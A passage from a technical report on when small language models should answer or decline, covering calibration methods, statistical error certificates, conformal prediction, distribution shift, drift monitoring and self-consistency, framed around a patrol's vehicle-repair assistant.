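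With a 60% threshold, the least certain answer shown can have up to a 40% chance of being wrong, but the average across the answers shown here is 22%. The table also shows that losing the link to the analyst raises the lowest cost from 100 to 654, even with the better cut-off.

Jais should decline every question, whether the link is up or down. Losing the link lowers the threshold for answering, but a weak model can still fall short of it. Even among the fifth of Jais's answers with the highest confidence, 45% are wrong, so answering those questions with the link down would incur a penalty of 819, compared with 800 for declining everything.

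The curves also allow a fair comparison between models that decline to answer at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%, so the first isn't necessarily better at abstaining. The paper therefore compares error rates at the same coverage.

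Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all coverage levels. Mariya's figures are 0.249 for Qwen and 0.529 for Jais. This average includes coverage levels a patrol would never choose, so the error rate at the intended coverage is more useful.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, and small models' confidence scores are often poor estimates of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A more common remedy is to recalibrate the scores on questions with known answers before applying the rule.

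Two of the three standard methods work on the log-odds of the confidence c, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). The log-odds are 0 when c is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, T:

new c = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling fits a slope a and a shift b:

new c = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

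Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the more confident group has the lower accuracy. Each group's accuracy then becomes the new score for the answers in it.

A model might assign 0.9 confidence to answers of which only 40% are right. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.2. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, which lowers the score to 0.63 with T = 4 and only to 0.51 with T = 100. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift of −2.6 lowers it to 0.40, which matches the model's accuracy on these answers.

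Shen proves that no temperature can repair such a model. If every confidence is above one half, all the log-odds are positive. Dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive, so every new confidence is still above one half, and so is their average. ECE is an average of gaps with their signs ignored, which can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Therefore, if accuracy is below one half,

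ECE > ½ − accuracy

In practice, the fitted temperature reached the maximum allowed value, 100, in eight of the 22 pairs of model and question set that Shen tested. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, ended with an ECE of 0.283, just above the theoretical minimum of 0.276. Platt scaling, which produced the corrected figure of 0.060 given earlier, avoids the problem because its shift can move scores below one half.

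The proof concerns a single stated confidence. When a model instead assigns probabilities to four options, temperature scaling divides each option's raw score by T, so the highest probability can fall as low as one in four. With this form, Mariya cut Qwen's ECE on the English questions from 0.388 to 0.068, and Jais's ECE on a set of Arabic medical questions from 0.308 to 0.042, although Jais got only 31% of the Arabic questions right. But nearly all of Jais's corrected scores on those questions fell into two groups averaging 0.27 and 0.33, so they were well calibrated but almost useless for choosing between answers.

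Shen's other proof shows why recalibration cannot help there. Let g be any strictly increasing adjustment to the confidence scores. An answer's confidence c is at least τ exactly when g(c) is at least g(τ), so the same answers pass a threshold of τ on the old scale and g(τ) on the new one. Every threshold on the new scale also has an equivalent on the old. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers pass, so the risk-coverage curve does not change.

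Temperature scaling of a stated confidence keeps questions in the same order, and so does Platt scaling if its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's pairs. Temperature scaling of four option probabilities can reorder some questions, because the result also depends on the options that the model did not choose. Isotonic regression can make the curve coarser because it gives several old scores the same new one. In Shen's tests, it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five on average, and sometimes to one, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold. Shen therefore used Platt scaling for the decisions, although isotonic regression had the lower ECE for several models.

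Recalibration still matters for decisions because it determines which point on the curve the software chooses. Moon applied an external threshold to P(True). At a threshold of 75%, the raw scores did worse than declining every question. After isotonic regression they did slightly better, and the threshold now had a real effect, as these averages over the twelve versions show.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
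|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

At the 90% threshold, accuracy fell just short of 90%, and the models answered almost no questions. The recalibration also used known answers from the same set of questions Moon tested it on, though never an item's own answer. An army could not arrange conditions this favourable for questions from the field.

### A certificate for the error rate

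An army may want evidence that the error rate will stay below a limit before it lets a model answer alone. The error rate on a test set is only an estimate and may be low by luck. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard statistical bound from 1934, allows for that luck. Its steps are:

1. Fix the threshold.
2. Give the model test questions drawn from the same source as the questions it will face.
3. Count the answers that pass the threshold, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
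4. Find the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would still have a 5% chance of occurring.
5. Certify the threshold if that rate is no higher than the limit.

If the true error rate is above the limit, this procedure issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time.

If the true error rate is R, the chance that n answers are all correct is (1 − R)^n. Certifying a limit of 10% when no errors are observed requires 0.9^n to be at most 0.05. This takes 29 answers, since 0.9^28 is 0.052 and 0.9^29 is 0.047. A limit of 1% takes 299. Only questions that the model answers count, so a model that declines 60% of the time would need about 73 test questions to produce 29 answers. A single error raises the requirement for the 10% limit from 29 answers to 46.

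Trying several thresholds and keeping the one that passes makes a lucky pass more likely. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in m independent tests, each with a 5% risk, as 1 − 0.95^m. For twenty tests this is 64%. Thresholds tried on the same questions are not independent, so the real figure is lower but hard to know. The simplest safe correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. This raises the number of error-free answers needed:

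| Thresholds tried | For a 10% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 299 |
| 5 | 44 | 459 |
| 20 | 57 | 597 |

Some methods avoid the need to correct for testing several thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes choosing the threshold on one set of questions and certifying it on another, which uses up some of the marked questions. *Learn then Test* (2021) recommends fixed-sequence testing. The tester lists the thresholds in a fixed order before looking at the results, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The order affects how often good thresholds pass. If the strictest threshold comes first, it may fail at once because so few answers get through.

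Shen used the Bonferroni correction, with 200 test questions for each pair of model and question set. The thresholds were the distinct confidence levels the model stated. Platt scaling did not invalidate the certificate, because it does not change the possible sets of answers, which were fixed before anyone checked which answers were right. Isotonic regression would have invalidated it, because it uses the marked answers to form its groups.

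At a limit of 20%, the procedure certified three of the 22 pairs. On separate questions, all three kept well below the limit.

| Model and questions | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At a limit of 10%, it certified none. Shen attributes this to the small number of test questions, which is only partly right. With about twenty thresholds to try, certification allows at most 24 errors in 200 answers for a 20% limit and at most eight for a 10% limit. The observed error rate therefore can't exceed about 12% or 4% respectively, which is roughly half the limit.

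Only one pair had an error rate below 10% before any abstention. Qwen2.5 14B got 8.2% of the ARC questions wrong, so it would make about 16 errors in 200, twice the number allowed. It would need roughly 2,200 test questions to have an even chance of a certificate, or about 800 if the tester had fixed one threshold in advance. This pair fails to qualify because the test set is too small. The other 21 pairs were wrong more than 10% of the time, so they could qualify only by declining questions they were likely to get wrong. A few might qualify with a much larger test, but most had an AUROC too close to 0.5 for any threshold to help.

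The results at the 20% limit are similar. Gemma 3 12B failed on ARC even though it got only 10.8% of the separate questions wrong. At that rate it would make about 22 errors in 200 questions, so a slightly unlucky sample was enough for it to miss the certificate. The other 18 refusals all involved models that were wrong on more than 20% of the questions, so the refusals were mainly due to the models' error rates.

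Even if a model makes no errors, 200 questions can support an error limit no lower than about 1.5% with one threshold and 3% with twenty, so stricter limits require more questions.

Under the patrol's penalties, a 20% certificate is useful only when the link is down. An answer with a 20% chance of being wrong carries an average penalty of 4, which is less than the penalty for going without help but four times the penalty for asking the analyst.

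### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction is instead designed to produce a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Mariya used the standard version. For each of m questions with known answers, the software records a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. It sorts these scores from smallest to largest and, for a target of 90%, takes the one at position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, that is the 90th score. If this score is 0.85, the software answers each new question with every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

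The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new question could equally well have come at any place among the test questions. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the other scores. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or performs poorly.

A bad model needs large sets to include the right answer often enough. Mariya found that the sets contained the right answer almost exactly as often as intended in all 24 settings tested. But to reach 90% on the English questions, Qwen's sets held an average of 2.5 of the four options, and Jais's held 3.4. More than half of Jais's English sets contained every option, so they gave the user no information. Sets can remain large even with a stronger pairing of model and test. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025),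 Llama 3.1 8B needed about 2.4 to 2.6 of four options to reach 95% on a general academic test, depending on the method.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so coverage can be lower for some groups of questions. When Qwen's set for an English question held a single option, which a soldier would naturally read as a confident answer, that option was right 87% of the time rather than 90%. For microbiology, the sets contained the right answer only 81% of the time, though that figure is based on just 74 questions.

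A short list could still help a patrol, since a mechanic given "leaking gasket or cracked cylinder head" knows what to inspect. But the method needs a list of options to choose from, and repair questions don't come with one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant for free text, conformal factuality, which makes a claim less specific until it meets the guarantee. For the truck, it might replace "the head gasket is leaking" with "the engine is losing coolant". *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the model still either answers or declines, with guarantees on both how often it answers and how likely an answer is to be correct. In the paper's experiments, 75% of the answers given were correct, which is enough for the patrol when the link is down but far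 too low when it is up.

Like Shen's certificate, *COIN* (2025) and *LEC* (2025) control the error rate among the answers shown, but their guarantees differ. *COIN* uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, so its limit holds with a stated confidence. *LEC* controls the expected error rate. With a limit of 15%, each wrong answer shown counts as +0.85 and each right one as −0.15, and the total must stay below zero on average. *LEC* lets more answers through, but a threshold set on a particular test set may give an error rate above the limit.

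Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, compared these approaches with their own, which adds a safety margin to the *LEC* condition and requires every stricter threshold to meet the resulting condition too. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about a passage, with a confidence score based on ten sampled answers. Using a limit of 15%, they repeated the procedure 100 times, each time randomly splitting the questions into one set for choosing the threshold and another for checking it.

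| Method | When the limit holds | Average error rate | Coverage | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No guarantee | 16.6% | 55.8% | 67% |
| Hoeffding, a cruder bound | With 95% confidence | 11.1% | 30.1% | 1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | With 95% confidence | 12.6% | 35.4% | 3% |
| *LEC* | On average over test sets | 14.8% | 45.8% | 27% |
| Lin and Dong | On average, for very large test sets | 14.5% | 42.6% | 14% |

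Without a correction, the loosest threshold that met the error limit on the first set later exceeded it two times out of three. The methods that control average error stayed within the limit on average, but the patrol carries one threshold chosen on one test set. With *LEC*, that threshold had about a one in four chance of letting through too many errors. Clopper-Pearson reduced the chance to 3%, but the patrol would get answers to 35 questions in a hundred instead of 46. When a wrong answer can wreck an engine, the lower risk is probably worth having fewer answers.

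These results are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the exact figures. On a set of medical questions, Lin and Dong report that a threshold accepting half of Qwen2.5 7B's answers let through 8.7 wrong answers per hundred questions, while a looser threshold accepting 55% let through only 6.4. Loosening a threshold on the same scores cannot reduce the number of wrong answers let through, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

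The method worked better with more questions for setting the threshold. With 100, it answered 31% of the passage questions, averaged over two models, and exceeded the error limit in 26% of splits. With 1,500, it answered 48% and exceeded the limit in 12%. With the error limit set at 5%, it found no acceptable threshold in 16% of splits, because the models had too few sufficiently reliable answers.

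All of these guarantees assume that the test questions and the patrol's questions come from the same source. Conformal sets need exchangeability, while Shen's certificate and Lin and Dong's method need the slightly stronger condition that every question is drawn independently. The scores must also come from the same procedure. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) found in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* that a change in quantization or sampling temperature is enough to break the guarantee.

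## Does a threshold set before deployment hold in the field?

The guarantees in the previous section hold only if field questions come from the same source as the test questions. When they do, thresholds are dependable. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split test sets into random halves and used one half to set a threshold for declining a chosen share of questions. On the other half, the share declined was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. A patrol's questions are not a random sample of the questions the army has tested, so this result does not show that a threshold will hold in the field.

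Suppose an army tests its repair model on questions about routine jobs and unusual faults. Of 100 answers that pass the threshold, 80 are about routine jobs, with 4 wrong, and 20 are about unusual faults, with 5 wrong. The error rate is 9%, just under a limit of 10%. On patrol, many of the routine jobs have already been done at the base, so 60 of every 100 answers shown are about unusual faults. If the model is as reliable on each kind of question as before, 2 answers about routine jobs and 15 about unusual faults are wrong. The error rate is now 17%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

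*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set thresholds for a 10% error limit on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then made half the questions hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the 47% to zero. The difficulty levels came from the model's own confidence, which makes the test somewhat artificial. When the levels came from another model's confidence, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials and the separate ones in 2%. An army could set separate thresholds for routine and unusual repairs, provided the software can tell them apart and the test set has enough of each.

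Changing the prompt can also invalidate a threshold. In the same study, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate among the answers shown from 7.3% to 20.3%.

### The same confidence on unfamiliar questions

Separate thresholds do not help if the new questions belong to no group in the test set. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on an equal mix of similar questions and questions from another collection, such as one based on news articles. When its confidence was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so a single threshold let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions. Declining every unfamiliar question would have lost many correct answers, because the model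 got 40 to 50% of these questions right in most collections.

They then trained a second, simpler model to predict whether each answer was right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training data combined familiar questions with one unfamiliar collection, and the test used a different unfamiliar collection. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of questions, up from 48% with BERT's own confidence. If it had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 75%. The gain was largest when the training and test collections were similar, so an army would need some idea of what its patrols will face.

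In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that choose from a list of options. They fitted a risk score on familiar tasks and two changes of subject they had anticipated, then certified a threshold for a 10% error limit. They tested three trained copies of each model in nine new settings, which gave 27 tests per model. The smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 tests when the score was the probability of the top option, and in 5 with the fitted score. The larger model exceeded it in 5 and 3 tests, respectively.

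Neither score picked out reliable answers in the hardest settings. When the smaller model classified bank customers' queries using 77 possible labels and financial news using 20 topics, even the 5% of answers in which it was most confident were wrong 30 to 60% of the time.

### Thresholds carried from one test to another

Shen chose thresholds to keep the error rate within 20% on ARC, a set of science questions, then reused them on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

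| Model | Error rate with no threshold | Answered | Error rate | Answered after recalibration | Error rate after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

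With four of the five thresholds, the models declined almost no questions. The two Qwen models and Gemma 3 12B got fewer than 13% of ARC questions wrong, so they could meet the limit without declining any. Shen's rule picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit, so the thresholds it chose for these models on ARC gave no protection against errors on TruthfulQA.

Recalibration here meant fitting a separate temperature for each test. This requires marked questions from the new test, which a patrol would not have. Recalibration almost fixed the problem for Gemma 3 12B, whose stated confidence was too high but ranked its TruthfulQA answers fairly well. It could not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence ranked its answers little better than chance. Gemma 3 4B needed a temperature of 57.8, which turns a stated confidence of 95% into 51%, and none of its answers then reached the threshold set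 on ARC.

The old threshold was still loose enough to let every answer from the Qwen models through. The 14-billion-parameter model needed a new threshold, such as the one Shen certified on TruthfulQA itself.

Some of these failures follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose a model would get a share μ of all questions wrong, and at most a share α of the answers shown may be wrong. Even if every declined answer is a wrong one, the share declined, d, must satisfy

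μ ≤ α × (1 − d) + d, which gives d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum share of questions a model must decline to keep its error rate on the rest within a limit. For Llama on TruthfulQA, with an overall error rate of 49.3% and a limit of 20%, that minimum is (0.493 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 37%. The threshold set on another dataset declined 4%. In tests of transfers between datasets where the model's overall error rate was above the limit, the error rate with a fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases.

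Thresholds can transfer better between similar tasks. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept error rates roughly on target on another, though results were worse than on the original.

### Silent errors and lost coverage

Ferdous changed only the quality of the photographs. For each 4-bit Qwen2-VL model, he set a threshold on internal confidence so that the model would answer 90% of clean food photographs, then applied the same threshold to damaged copies. The figures are per 100 photographs.

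| Model | Photographs | Answered | Wrong answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Clean | 90 | 2 |
| 2B | Strong glare | 65 | 12 |
| 2B | Very low light | 48 | 6 |
| 7B | Clean | 90 | 0 |
| 7B | Strong glare | 44 | 0 |
| 7B | Very low light | 39 | 0 |

In strong glare, the smaller model showed 12 wrong answers that had passed the same threshold as the right ones, so a user would have had no reason to doubt them. The larger model's confidence fell far enough in bad light for the threshold to catch every error, but the model answered fewer than half the questions.

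Lost coverage is easier to notice, but it can do more harm when the link is down. In very low light, the 7-billion-parameter model would have been right about 80 of the 100 photographs. With the threshold, it declined 61 questions, including 41 it would have answered correctly and 20 it would have answered wrongly. Under the patrol's assumed losses from the previous section, declining those 61 questions has a loss of 61 if an analyst can take them and 488 if nobody can. Answering all 100 would have a loss of 400, so the patrol would have been better off without a threshold when the link was down.

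The larger model's perfect record also rests on only 39 answers, so its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Ferdous found that the model's confidence ranked answers less well in the worst light and recommends checking each image's quality before giving it to the model.

### Watching for change without the right answers

A patrol without a link has no analyst to mark a sample of the model's answers every day and correct the threshold. It learns the right answer only when a repair works or a mechanic opens the engine, and often never learns it. Most of the answers it can check are ones it acted on, so they provide little evidence about the questions the model declined.

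This also rules out most methods that adjust the threshold during deployment, because they need to know whether each answer was right. Kotte tried one of these, adaptive conformal inference, and it exceeded the limit on 14 of the same 16 transfers. However, the rule as printed lowers the threshold after an error, which lets more answers through, so the result is weak evidence against a rule that raises the threshold after an error.

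A disconnected device can still track its coverage, the share of questions it answers. A model that normally declines one photograph in ten has only about a 1% chance of declining four or more out of ten, so doing so suggests that something has changed. Falling coverage would have given a warning for both of Ferdous's models, but not for four of Shen's five, which answered at least 96% of the TruthfulQA questions.

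Saeed and colleagues tested several other warning signs. They gave their models 200 familiar questions followed by 200 from a changed setting, and counted how often each sign raised an alarm. For the first two signs in the table, the software kept a running total of departures from the usual level and raised an alarm when the total grew too large. For the third, it checked whether the model was choosing each answer about as often as usual. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

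| What the software watched | New subject | New mix of right answers | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 97% | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| Distance from familiar questions | 98% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| How often the model chose each answer | 94% | 99% | 64% | 10% |

New subjects were easy to detect, usually within about 20 questions. The first two signs did not reveal a new mix of right answers, because each question still looked ordinary. A patrol might see this in a sandy region where clogged filters suddenly cause most breakdowns. Counting diagnoses would reveal the change after about 36 questions, but the software would first have to sort free-text replies by type of fault. Missing such a change may do little harm, since a new mix did not always reduce accuracy in these tests.

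An alarm alone does not make the answers safer. After an alarm, the researchers switched to a stricter threshold. On general academic questions, this reduced the share of runs that exceeded the 10% error limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one, because many of its wrong answers had high confidence.

Warning signs based on the question also miss cases where the right answer is not among the options. When the researchers removed the right option, leaving only wrong ones, the 4-billion-parameter model using one version of the fitted score still answered about 83% of the questions. The text of each question was unchanged, so its distance from familiar questions did not change either. A model on patrol could similarly answer when the true cause of a breakdown is missing from the causes that the patrol's software lists for it.

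Falling agreement among answers is another possible warning, but it can also be misleading. When the right option was missing, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the same answer 82% of the time after the researchers reordered the options. Agreement was lower, at 77%, when the right option was present and the researchers had only added a near-copy of another option.

### Weighting the old test questions

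If the army knows how the field questions differ from the test questions, it can correct for the difference without new answers. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each test question, x, a weight:

w(x) = frequency of x in the field / frequency of x in the test

In the earlier repair example, unusual faults rose from 20% to 60% of the answers shown, so each gets a weight of 3. Routine jobs fell from 80% to 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The 4 test errors on routine jobs and 5 on unusual faults then count as 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 3 = 17, out of a total weight of 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100. This gives the field error rate of 17% before anyone has marked any field answers.

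Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to build a set of possible answers. For a 90% target, the software sorts the test questions' scores and moves up the list until it reaches 90% of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new question, which is treated as if its score were at the top. If the new question has more than 10% of the total weight, the software can't reach the target within the list and has to include every option.

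The method needs unmarked field questions to estimate the weights, and a patrol's laptop could collect these while disconnected. It also needs the relation between questions and right answers to stay the same. If a new engine variant has a different temperature limit, the same question has a different right answer, and weighting cannot correct for that. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of question that the test set does not contain.

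Estimating weights for text is hard. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each question to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and train a classifier to distinguish field questions from test questions. Questions that look more like field questions get more weight. Because these lists often hold hundreds of numbers, a large shift can give a new question an extreme weight. They replace its weight with the largest one among the test questions, which helps keep the sets small enough to be useful.

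Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case with a maximum weight of 21, where some error bounds are as loose as they would be with a test set 21 times smaller. Shen's 200 questions would then count as fewer than ten.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on knowing the weights. Its method aims to certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered, since a model can meet an error limit by declining nearly everything. The method issued certificates in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of the certificates was false, but the method issued none when it was applied to a real change, from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles.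 The paper also proves that no method can work for every shift if only the maximum weight is known.

### Repair after reconnection

When the link returns, the laptop can send its log to analysts, who mark a sample of the questions and set a new threshold. The sample should be random and include questions the model declined, because analysts cannot tell from the shown answers alone whether a looser threshold would have been safe.

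*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measured how many marked questions are needed to set a new threshold. It set a threshold for Llama 3.1 8B on a hard academic test, then tested the model on ARC, with an error limit of 10%. With the old threshold, the model answered 29% of the ARC questions, and weighting the old questions raised this to 38%. Using only marked questions from ARC, the method could not certify a threshold with 25, but the model answered 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. When the 100 new questions were combined with the old ones, it answered only 36%, so an army with enough new questions may do better to discard the old ones. If a patrol asks ten questions a day and analysts can establish the right answer to three of them, collecting 100 takes about five weeks.

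Open questions were harder. When models moved from one set of trivia questions to another, they answered nothing, even with 500 marked questions from the new set. The study attributes this to differences between the two sets, but the new marked questions alone should have corrected for those. More likely, the models made too many errors on the new set for any threshold to meet the error limit.

A new certificate can also be wrong. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new tasks and certified a threshold for each using 160 marked questions. On financial news, the 4-billion-parameter model answered only 7.3% of questions and got 27% of those wrong, nearly three times the error limit. On customer requests, including some outside its listed options, it answered 67% with 3.5% wrong.

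The patrol could receive a correction over even a brief or weak link, because a new threshold is a single number and Platt scaling needs only two. Marking the model's answers as right or wrong takes longer, and by the time analysts finish, the patrol may be driving different vehicles over different ground.

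## Can asking the same model again replace a second opinion?

A patrol without a communications link can't ask an analyst, but it can ask its own model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This catches errors that change between attempts. But if the model repeats the same wrong answer, the agreement makes that answer look more reliable than it is.

### Five answers to one question

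A model can answer the same question in different ways because the software can pick each token at random, following the model's probabilities. Suppose the patrol asks why its engine is overheating and collects five answers:

1. The head gasket is leaking.
2. Leaking head gasket.
3. It's a leak in the head gasket.
4. The thermostat is stuck shut.
5. The water pump has failed.

The first three answers mean the same thing, so the five answers form three groups, of three, one and one. Self-consistency returns the answer from the largest group and can use that group's share, here 3/5 or 0.6, as the confidence score.

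Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, computes it from the groups' shares, q_1 to q_C:

H = −(q_1 × log₂ q_1 + … + q_C × log₂ q_C)

Shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.37 bits. For five answers, entropy ranges from 0 bits when they all have the same meaning to 2.32 when all their meanings differ. If the last two answers had both named the thermostat as the cause, the largest share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would fall to 0.97 because the answers would be split between two causes instead of three.

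Grouping is easy when the answers are letters. For free text, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) groups two answers only if a second, smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. "The head gasket is leaking" implies "the engine has a fault", but not the reverse, so those two answers would go in separate groups.

Mudgal gives an example from Qwen2.5 0.5B. On a question whose right answer was B, five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their entropy, 1.92 bits, was high enough for the software to send the question to a larger model, which answered B. In the best case, such referrals raised accuracy from 15% to 65%, though on 50 questions at most. The larger model in that case had 3.8 billion parameters, so a laptop with room for it could ask it first.

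Mudgal also concludes that token probabilities are useless in models this small, because they were almost always close to 1, including for the "D" in this example. That conflicts with the sampling result, because if the model had given "D" a probability above 99.9%, five samples under the same settings would almost certainly all have been D. Token probabilities were informative in Khan and colleagues' slightly larger Qwen model, so the problem probably lies in how Mudgal measured them.

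### When a majority is more accurate

If each of five answers is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

so a majority would be right 68% of the time.

This calculation assumes a 60% chance on every question. A model might instead get the same 60 questions in a hundred right every time and repeat the same wrong answers to the other 40. The majority would then be right 60% of the time, and agreement among the five answers would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, its accuracy on single answers is again 60%. A majority of five raises accuracy on the first half to 99% but lowers it on the second half to 16%, so overall accuracy falls to 58%.

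In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much of a model's error repeats when it is asked the same question again. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, similar to a patrol asking how much fuel a long detour will take. The answers came from 15 open models, 11 of them with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which is fixed, and a remainder that varied between answers. In the median model, the fixed part accounted for 91% of the variance.

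Averaging can remove only the remainder. If ρ is the fixed share of the variance, N answers are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a ρ of 0.906, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. The measured error of the average of 30 answers was lower than that of a single answer by a median of 1.7% and by 5.4% at most. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the errors on each question had been as likely to be too high as too low.

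Making the answers more varied didn't help. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of the group average changed by at most about 1%.

Letting five copies of a model read and revise one another's answers was no better. After two rounds, the spread of answers had shrunk by 93%, but the fixed error was unchanged. This makes agreement a misleading confidence check for a patrol, because the copies end up agreeing whether or not they are right. Copies that revised their own answers without seeing the others' improved by about as much.

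These results are for estimates that the models made without extended reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite earlier work in which voting over several chains of reasoning improved accuracy on problems with discrete answers. Asking again may therefore help more with questions that require a calculation, because a model is less likely to repeat an arithmetic slip than a false belief.

### Errors that repeat

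Disagreement among a model's answers can warn of an error even if voting doesn't make the answers more accurate, but there is no such warning when the model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs when the wrong answers were all of one kind.

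| Signal | Errors that change | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained signals on errors that change between samples and usually the worst on errors that repeat. The second result follows almost directly from how semantic entropy is defined, since wrong answers that never vary have near-zero entropy and right answers can't score much lower. The results for the other two signals are more informative, because repetition doesn't make them fail by definition. Yet repeated errors also tend to have high token probabilities, and the model often judges them correct when asked to check.

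How common these errors are depends on how strictly researchers define repetition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on one set of questions. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) took three samples per question, looked only at questions where all three were wrong, and counted an error as repeated if at least two matched. By that looser standard, 59 to 77% of errors were repeated for Qwen2.5 7B and 62 to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the question set. For example, one model answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football.

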